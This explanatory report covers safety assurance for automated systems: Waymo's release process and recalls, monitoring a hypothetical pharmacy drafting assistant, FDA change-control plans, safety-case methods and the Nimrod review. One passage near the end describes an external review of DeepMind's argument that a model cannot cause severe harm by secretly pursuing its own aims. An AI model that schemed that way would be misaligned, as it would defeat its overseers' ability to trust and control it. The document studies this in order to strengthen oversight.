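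Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* describes a similar routine for Miami, Orlando and three Texas cities. The company compares the cars' driving in the new city with an established baseline, looks for local differences and adjusts the software where necessary. The cars then drive with no specialist on board before the public can ride. Waymo has often let its employees ride at this stage.

Invited riders come next. In San Antonio, a limited number of people with Waymo's app could get a ride from February 2026 (WLRN, *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*, 2026). The service opened to everyone nearly eight months later, on 14 October (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). San Diego and Tampa opened fully on the same day, only six weeks after taking their first public riders. Tens of thousands of people had signed up for access in those two cities and Denver (Compton, *Waymo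 expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

Waymo grew quickly in 2026. In February it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week. By September it had over 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities (*Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa*, 2026). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five places within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

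### Waymo's release criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo, sets out twelve criteria that the company uses to judge a new version of its software. Several concern driving, including predicted collisions per million miles, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and how often cars stop improperly or get stranded. Others concern the development work, such as whether engineers have completed the hazard analyses and dealt with reported bugs.

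Each criterion has an owner, who writes a report on the new version. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before each review, so nobody should be able to lower them after seeing the results.

The board decides whether and how to release a version. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, install the update on part of the fleet first, cap the fleet's total mileage, and divide those miles between cities. The division matters because the same software may allow driving in moderate rain everywhere, but some cities get more of that rain than others.

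No criterion outranks the others, and the board combines them by judgement, although single events have blocked or restricted releases in the past. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, so an outsider can't check whether a version met them, or tell whether riders in San Antonio were waiting for release approval or for more cars.

Other companies also struggle to decide how safe is safe enough. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test automated driving, reported no generally effective way to set the standard. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to judge readiness.

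### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo claims that its cars are involved in 11 times fewer serious-injury collisions than human drivers. Such figures depend on which human drivers and roads the company chooses for comparison. Webb and colleagues themselves wrote in 2020 that nobody had found a fully satisfactory set of measures.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that robotaxi companies have driven too few miles to support claims about deaths. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that driverless cars cause deaths no more often than American drivers. The calculation again uses the 3/n rule, applied to the American rate at the time of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

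The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's software passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that October. At that pace it would have reached roughly 230 million by November 2026, and probably more, because the fleet is growing. But many versions of the software drove those miles, and a strict count would restart with each important change.

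Comparisons of single crashes can mislead too. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near her school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo as saying that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting her, and that its model predicted an attentive human would have hit her at about 14. This comparison takes the car's initial speed as given, but a careful driver who had noticed the other children and the crossing guard might already have slowed down. NHTSA is investigating how the car was supposed to behave near a school.

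### The school-bus failures

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, and wait until the bus turns off the lights and retracts the arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove past while the signals were still on.

Waymo explained one cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a stopped car was in the school bus's way, so the car moved off. The old feature caused this fault only after another part changed. A team that tested only the changed part could easily miss such a fault, so it should rerun its main hazard tests after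 every change.

The problem surfaced in several ways. Waymo's monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour and passed a bus on 22 September. A news report about an incident in Atlanta that day led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. In Austin, the school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

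On 30 October Waymo decided to release a fix before its next regular release, and it installed the fix on the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The fix stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of a school bus's way. On 20 November the school district complained of five violations since 5 November, some of which may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

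In a short NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times, whether it had a suitable fix and whether it would file a recall. The district told CBS News that Waymo had refused to stop (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. They already had the new software, so none had to go to a garage.

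That December the school district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. Further violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

The January incident had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote human assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The November fix changed the software's priorities, so it could not have prevented a wrong answer from a person.

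There may have been other causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault in the August release, but Austin alone had documented 19 violations by late November. Atlanta's schools counted nine, starting in May, three months before that release. Waymo had fixed one cause, but parents and regulators wanted to know whether the cars would stop for buses.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. Even allowing for the summer holiday, that is a marked improvement on the 24 violations in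 Austin between August and mid-January. The lack of citations is weaker evidence about cities where buses have no cameras.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that the cars did better around school buses than people did. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to drivers, compared with 24 for Waymo, but these figures don't show which did better without the number of buses each group met. An assistant police chief in Austin made another comparison, saying that about 98 per cent of people ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second ticket. Unlike a ticket, which corrects only one driver, a software fix can correct a whole fleet, but every car in the fleet can repeat the mistake until the fix works.

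### Stopping and starting again

A stop rule can apply to just part of a service. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of switching a system off temporarily on certain stretches of road.

Waymo similarly restricted its cars in April 2026 after an empty one detected floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, slowed down and kept going. That same day, Waymo barred its cars from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still working on the permanent fix when it filed the recall in May.

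Construction zones on freeways were harder. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it had found and dealt with the root causes. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, after a software update.

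Waymo's first condition for resuming mainly covered planned and announced closures. The second was better because it required an explanation of why the cars went wrong. The pharmacy's stop rule should likewise require the team to reproduce an error and show that the fix removes it before the assistant goes back into use.

The seven cars also illustrate correlated errors, since they made much the same mistake in one day. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo cars froze and blocked traffic during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out. Thousands of separate good trips on ordinary days would have been poor evidence about how the cars would behave in such an event.

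### Monitoring after release

Favarò and colleagues use monitoring to check whether a version performs as the company predicted when it approved the release. The pharmacy can do the same if it writes down the figures it expects beforehand, such as 50 false alerts a month. A named person then has to compare the actual figures with the expected ones and have the authority to stop the service.

Drift is a gradual change in what the system receives or how well it works. If a new weight-loss injection becomes popular, the share of messages about it may rise from 1 to 15 per cent, though the test cases barely covered it. This change shows the team which answers to read next, even though it isn't an error.

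Overrides are cases where a pharmacist rejects or substantially changes a draft. A rising override rate suggests that the assistant is getting worse or that customers are asking harder questions. A falling rate may mean that the drafts have improved or that pharmacists have stopped reading them carefully. Planting errors in some drafts and checking whether pharmacists catch them can show which explanation is right.

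Complaints arrive late, but they come from people the developer doesn't control. The cameras on Austin's buses were also outside the developer's control. The pharmacy could ask local doctors to report any patient who arrives with puzzling advice.

Near misses give an earlier warning than injuries because they are more common, so the pharmacy should record every dangerous draft that a pharmacist catches as a near miss.

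Specialists should also review a random sample of drafts, including those that nobody complained about. If 1 draft in 100 contains a particular fault, reviewing 50 drafts gives a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one example, and reviewing 200 gives an 87 per cent chance. The team can add a second sample of drafts about emergencies and high-risk medicines, but should report the results of the two samples separately.

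### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

In the United States, a company that sells a medical device usually needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its AI every few months could have to apply each time. Since late 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

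According to the FDA's guidance of December 2024, a plan has three parts:

- a description of each planned change, specific enough for the FDA to understand and for the company to verify
- a protocol for making and testing the change, which covers the data, retraining, pass marks and how the company will install the update and inform users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, singly and together

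For example, the maker of a tool that finds fractures on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from two more types of scanner. The protocol could require the new version to find at least 95 per cent of fractures in a secret set of images from each new type, and to do no worse than the old version on the original scanners. If the new version fails, the company can't release it under the plan. The company also couldn't use the plan to make the tool diagnose lung disease, because the device has to stay within its intended use.

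A plan is essentially a release gate that a regulator has checked beforehand. It works well when the product's builder controls the model, but many products depend on a supplier's general model. The builder then doesn't know what the supplier will change next or what data the supplier will use, so it can describe its own tests in detail but can say little about the change or the retraining. A plan might cover a move between two named versions of a model, but it is harder to see how it could cover whatever the supplier releases next.

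A builder in this position can keep its current version fixed, run the new one silently beside it, repeat the secret tests and then go back to an earlier stage of release. The notice period in its contract limits how much it can learn about the new version. At 200 uses a day, a 30-day period gives 6,000 uses, which, if all are without an error, would support a claim that the error rate is no higher than 1 in 2,000. The builder can't return to the old version once the supplier withdraws it, so the pharmacists need to remain able to answer every message themselves, with enough staff to do so.

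### The cost of waiting and the cost of going early

Delaying release can harm people when the existing service is bad. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and David Groves, compared releasing driverless cars when they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers with waiting until they were nearly perfect. Early release saved more lives in the great majority of modelled futures, sometimes hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

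The argument is strong if the cars really are 10 per cent safer, but nobody knows this for certain before release. Suppose the pharmacies' present service makes 3 serious errors in 10,000 answers, and the assistant will make either 1 or 10. Over 30,000 uses, the assistant would prevent 6 errors at the lower rate or add 21 at the higher rate. If the owner has to choose between full release and waiting, she should release only if she is more than 78 per cent sure that the assistant has the lower error rate.

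Releasing in stages makes that choice less stark. If a pharmacist checks the drafts, customers can have quicker answers now, and most dangerous drafts won't reach them. The owner also gains evidence that she couldn't get by waiting.

Releasing early can also cause delay. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had hit her. California suspended the company's permits, partly because officials said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

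The Austin school district had asked Waymo to pause service in the city for about eight hours on school days. Once violations continued after the November fix, and nobody had published a full explanation, the pause was the better choice. It would have left some passengers without a ride during those hours for a few weeks, but the children crossing the road had never agreed to take part in a test. Waymo could reply that its passengers would otherwise have used human drivers, who also pass school buses. That argument depends on how often each kind of driver does so per bus, and Waymo gave no such rate in its public statements.

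## Judging the finished safety case

When the pharmacy assistant is ready for use beyond its first shop, the team will have a hazard log, test results, trial records and months of monitoring data. A reviewer could read all of it and still not know whether the assistant is safe enough, because a collection of good results doesn't show what each one proves or what is missing. The safety case has to combine this evidence into one argument that the reviewer can challenge.

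### A claim tree for the pharmacy assistant

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "pharmacists catch nearly all serious errors". Evidence is a record that establishes a fact, such as a log of the errors pharmacists caught. The argument is the reasoning from that fact to the claim.

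People who collect evidence can easily leave out the argument linking it to the claim, because the link seems obvious to them. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework for frontier models that put evidence directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two.

Goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, draws the whole argument as a tree. GSN calls claims "goals" and puts them in rectangles. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how a goal breaks down into smaller ones. Circles hold the evidence, and boxes with rounded sides hold the context. Written as a list, a small tree for the pharmacy assistant might look like this:

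- Goal 1: The assistant is acceptably safe for drafting answers to adults' questions about their medicines.
  - Context: One pharmacy, weekdays and Saturdays, one named version of the model, with a pharmacist checking every draft. "Acceptably safe" means that no more than 1 answer in 10,000 reaches a customer with a serious error.
  - Strategy: Deal with emergencies first, then multiply the rate of bad drafts by the share that pharmacists miss.
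    - Goal 2: The form shows every customer the emergency number before they type.
      - Evidence: Staged messages at all hours, including holidays.
    - Goal 3: No more than 1 draft in 500 contains a serious error.
      - Evidence: A second pharmacist reread 1,500 drafts and found no serious error.
    - Goal 4: Pharmacists catch at least 95 per cent of serious errors whenever the service is open.
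      - Evidence: Pharmacists caught all 60 planted errors.

The arithmetic is the same as for the staged release, and a busy owner might well sign the case.

### Finding the claim that lacks support

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what a test measured from the useful claim drawn from it. For each piece of evidence, a reviewer can write the two side by side and ask what connects them.

For Goal 4, the reviewer opens the log and finds that the team planted all 60 errors on weekday mornings, because nobody had time on Saturdays. The test shows that pharmacists caught 60 errors on quiet mornings, but the safety case has to cover every hour that the service is open. It gives no reason to think that pharmacists would catch errors as reliably on a Saturday, and the team's own hazard table describes a pharmacist with forty drafts waiting. If pharmacists caught only 70 per cent of errors on Saturdays,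 about 1 answer in 1,700 would still contain a serious error when it reached the customer, six times the tolerable rate.

The team can either plant errors on Saturdays to collect more evidence or exclude Saturdays from Goal 1. Narrowing the claim is equally acceptable and much quicker.

The reviewer also has to check how the claims in the tree connect. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are all true, the larger one must be true as well. To test this, the reviewer can assume that Goals 2, 3 and 4 are true and try to think of a customer who still gets hurt. For example, a man with a swollen face might scroll past the emergency number, describe his symptoms, and wait three hours in the Saturday queue for an accurate answer. Checking the existing evidence would not have revealed this problem, because none of the goals covers waiting. The tree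 needs a Goal 5 about how quickly somebody opens an urgent message.

### The four parts of the BIG argument

The tree covers one service and leaves out a lot, including whether the service is fair and what the model's supplier has tested. The Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument, by Habli and colleagues at York, is a four-part plan for the whole safety case.

The ethics argument has to show that the people affected, or someone who represents them, can understand and accept the trade-offs between safety and other values. For instance, the pharmacy's form asks who will take the medicine, which prevents mix-ups between a mother and her son but makes customers reveal something private. And if the pharmacy moves staff from the telephone to the drafts, older customers who never use the form get a worse service, which a case covering only the assistant's errors would miss.

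The system safety argument covers the assistant together with the staff, the records and the queue. In it, the team has to show that it found the hazards and that its controls, including backups, monitoring and human oversight, suit them. Most of the pharmacy's tree belongs to this argument, which follows the pattern of the SACE method described earlier.

The third part of the case covers any model that a developer trained for one purpose. For example, if the pharmacy also uses a small model to recognise emergency messages, this part has to follow AMLAS in justifying the model's training data, test data and target for missed emergencies.

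The last part covers the general-purpose model that writes the drafts. It has to show which dangerous capabilities the model has and how well its safeguards work, using evaluations, independent audits and attempts to break it. The pharmacy can't produce this evidence itself. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) says that customers would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the model, but that frontier developers do not currently provide one. The pharmacy should state that this evidence is missing and make sure that the system part of its argument does not depend on it.

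"Balanced" means that the developer doesn't sacrifice values such as fairness for safety without justification. "Grounded" means that technical results connect to hazards and other established safety ideas. Habli and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors know that a drug which raises blood pressure is dangerous for a patient whose pressure is already high, so engineers should penalise the model for recommending it to such a patient. "Integrated" means that claims in one part can change those in another. In the pharmacy, a web designer might move the emergency number to the bottom of the form to make it look tidier. The small model would then have to catch emergencies from people who would previously have seen the number and called it, and its old target might be too lax.

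A team can use the BIG argument to see where each claim belongs and still fill in all four parts badly, so a reviewer has to test each claim.

### From Windscale to the Nimrod

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases after the Windscale fire, as its regulation was moving away from detailed rules. The regulator would set goals, and the operators, who knew their plants best, would show how they met them. Other industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters. Habli and colleagues list offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

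In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, and the independent adviser had not checked the work properly. He also found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

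People who are sure of the answer tend to treat the safety case as a form to complete. Here, a reviewer could have found strong grounds for refusing the safety case just by counting the open hazards.

### Objections to safety cases

Habli and colleagues promote safety cases but acknowledge critics' complaint that there is little robust evidence that the approach works. Industries adopt it because it looks sensible. Accident records can't easily show whether safety cases work, because British industries usually introduced them after a disaster and changed other things at the same time.

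A smaller experiment could at least test whether a safety case helps reviewers. Researchers could remove a few important results from a set of evidence, give half of the reviewers the loose documents and the other half a claim tree, and count how many in each group notice the gaps. A regulator can reasonably ask for a safety case in a new sector, where no proven checklist exists, but until somebody shows that safety cases have a benefit, it should not treat the existence of a case as evidence of safety.

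Developers of frontier models have even less basis for citing the record of older industries. Feakins and colleagues point out that the usual reason for adopting safety cases in AI is their use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. This reason holds only if developers also adopt the methods those industries use alongside safety cases, such as hazard analysis from the start of development. A safety case that rests on tests around release leaves out those methods.

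#### A pull towards the hoped-for answer

Someone writing a safety case is trying to justify a release, so they will notice supporting evidence more readily than problems. Bloomfield and Rushby call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards of assurance. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That is a fair defence of good practice, but Greenblatt is worried about what people will do under pressure, and the Nimrod review suggests he is right to worry.

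The best remedy is to have someone argue against the safety case. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, the team records each doubt about any part of the argument as a "defeater", and must refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk before the case is finished. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, drew on 46 papers to work out what a record of a doubt should contain. They organise it under six questions. A card for the pharmacy might read:

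| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the doubt? | Nobody knows how many errors pharmacists catch on Saturdays |
| Who raised it? | The outside reviewer, a hospital pharmacist |
| When? | During the review of the first shop's case, before the service spread |
| Where does it apply? | Goal 4, on Saturdays only |
| Why does it matter? | Pharmacists have less time, and a missed error could kill someone |
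| How will the team deal with it? | Weekdays only until a Saturday test. Reopen the card if the Saturday workload rises by a fifth |

Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards in only two case studies, so their benefit is unproven. But the cards take very little work, and a later reviewer can use them to see which doubts the team has already considered.

A reviewer can also resist wishful thinking by asking how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose the small model handles 300 test emergencies without a miss. This would happen about 74 per cent of the time if the model misses 1 emergency in 1,000, but only 0.2 per cent of the time if it misses 1 in 50, so the result is strong evidence for the lower rate over the higher one. Now suppose that every pharmacist says in a survey that she reads each draft carefully. Nearly all of them would say so whether or not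 it was true, so the survey provides almost no evidence that they do.

#### False precision

A reviewer's confidence in a whole safety case is hard to reduce to one number. If she is 95 per cent sure of each of the four smaller goals, including the new one about waiting, she has a 5 per cent doubt about each. In the worst case the doubts add up, and she can be only 80 per cent sure that all four are true. With 20 such claims, the worst-case doubt reaches 100 per cent, which leaves no guaranteed minimum confidence. To be 95 per cent sure of all 20 by this method, she would have to be 99.75 per cent sure of each, and people can't judge their own confidence that finely.

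A safety case should not give a figure to something nobody has counted. "60 out of 60" is a count, while "95 per cent sure that the hazard list is complete" is an opinion. Both belong in the case, but the opinion should be stated in words, with the name of the person who holds it.

Even real counts depend on simplifications, such as treating planted errors as typical of real ones. Barrett and colleagues found that looking for such simplifications, and asking whether each is true enough for the decision, was one of the most valuable additions to current practice. The team could compare the planted errors with real errors that pharmacists caught. If the real errors are subtler, the figure of 1 in 10,000 is too optimistic.

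#### Paperwork in place of thought

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases written only to justify a decision somebody has already made. Language models make these easier to produce because they can write a coherent case in minutes, whereas writing one used to force at least the author to understand the system. Barrett and colleagues warn that a safety case may therefore no longer show that anybody understands the risks.

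One proposal is to test the person who makes the decision. She should be able to explain the case, reason with it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. She should also list what she doesn't understand and say whether it matters. For example, a reviewer could ask the pharmacy's owner what follows if pharmacists catch only 80 per cent of errors. An owner who understands the case can work out that the rate of serious errors reaching customers rises to 1 in 2,500, and will say that she would go back to an earlier stage, while one who has only signed it will have to search the document for an answer.

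Barrett and colleagues designed such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone, so we don't know how well the tests distinguish understanding from good preparation. They would at least be difficult to pass if nobody had read the safety case.

### When the case stops holding

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined a published argument that one of Google DeepMind's models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Many of the problems they encountered could arise in any sector.

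They could not tell what the system was, because "the model" might have meant only the language model or also its memory, tools and safeguards. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or the whole of Google. A pharmacy's case has the same fault if it describes "the assistant" without listing the records the assistant can read.

The reviewers also wanted the case to cover how long it was valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it. This matters most when the developer is trying to change something the case relies on. DeepMind's argument depended on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which make a product more useful. The pharmacy's case may rely on customers asking simple questions while its advertisements encourage them to ask about anything.

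After an unannounced update by the supplier, as Lee and colleagues point out, the system in use may no longer be the one that the case describes. The pharmacy's case should therefore name the events that start a new review:

- The supplier changes the model, or the developer changes its instructions or the records it can read.
- The pharmacy adds a shop, a language, a group of customers or a new kind of question.
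- The number of drafts per pharmacist rises above the level in the trial.
- A monitored figure leaves the range that the case predicted.
- Somebody reports a kind of error that is not in the hazard log.
- A year passes without any of these.

The last trigger is included because slow changes may never set off the others. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports a similar mix of triggers at OpenAI, which will consider updating the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and will revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new connection increases the risk.

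Each trigger also needs a rule for what happens during the review. If the model changes, the assistant should return to an earlier stage of release immediately, but the service can stay open during the yearly review.

### Questions for a reviewer in a new sector

A reviewer who doesn't know the sector can still ask for specific records. If the developer offers a presentation instead, those records may not exist.

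| Question | Record that would answer it | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the system, and who may use it for what? | Intended-use statement and list of versions | The case names a product but no model version |
| Which hazards would remain if every output were correct? | Hazard log and map of the work | None |
| What did specialists change, and what advice did the developer reject? | Minutes and the developer's written replies | A list of eminent names |
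| Who set the pass marks, and how many versions failed? | Dated test plan and record of every attempt | The plan is newer than the first results |
| Do the tests cover rare, severe cases? | Results for each level of severity | One overall score |
| What happens at the busiest hour? | Trial logs and planted-error results, by hour | Only averages |
| Are the people served any better off? | Outcome data, or research that links the improved step to outcomes | Only satisfaction surveys |
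| What does the case assume about the supplier's model? | Contract and shared hazard table | Each company thought the other had tested it |
| Which doubts remain, and who accepted them? | Defeater cards | The author raised all of them, or there are none |
| Who can stop the service, and has anyone practised it? | Release plan and records of drills | Only a manager who is away at weekends |
| When does the case expire? | List of triggers and record of past reviews | The model has changed since the last signature |
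| Does the person who signs understand the case? | Notes of her answers to unprepared questions | A consultant answers for her |

The reviewer should start with the claim that would hurt people most if it were false and trace it back to the raw record, such as the log of planted errors. Checking one important claim thoroughly reveals more than reading the summary of every claim.

### How much evidence the stakes call for

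The DeepMind reviewers judged how critical a system is by the severity of the possible harm, how many dangerous situations it will meet, and how easily people can control what happens. The same pharmacy could have systems at three levels:

| Stakes | Example | Evidence that suits | Who should judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A chatbot gives opening hours and parking advice | A page of claims, a few dozen real questions and a complaints log | The shop manager |
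| Middle | The assistant drafts answers about medicines and a pharmacist checks each one | Hazard analysis, secret test cases, a silent trial, planted errors at busy times and a staged release | A specialist from outside the project |
| High | The assistant answers any question about medicines by itself | All of the above, evidence about customers' health, and a separate control that works when the model fails | An independent team with access to the raw records |

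When the stakes are high, a safety case needs other kinds of evidence as well as more tests. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing a model from the outside, without understanding how it works, gives very low confidence. They therefore prefer to add a separate guard that engineers can verify thoroughly. In the pharmacy, the guard might be an ordinary program that blocks any answer containing a dose above the leaflet's maximum. It would not catch every dangerous answer, so the case would still have to describe what protects customers from the rest. If nothing does, the reviewer should reject the case, however many tests the assistant has passed.

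The stakes of the decision depend on how much harm could happen before anyone noticed a mistake and whether they could undo it. If the owner lets one shop use the assistant for a month, with every draft checked twice, they can reverse that decision within an afternoon. Closing the telephone line and dismissing the staff who answered it is much harder to reverse, so it needs stronger evidence even if the software is identical.

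The DeepMind reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or four months of one person's work in total, to produce a single round of comments. A small pharmacy can't pay for that, but several pharmacies could share a review of the parts their safety cases have in common. Each would then need to check only its own staffing, records and opening hours.
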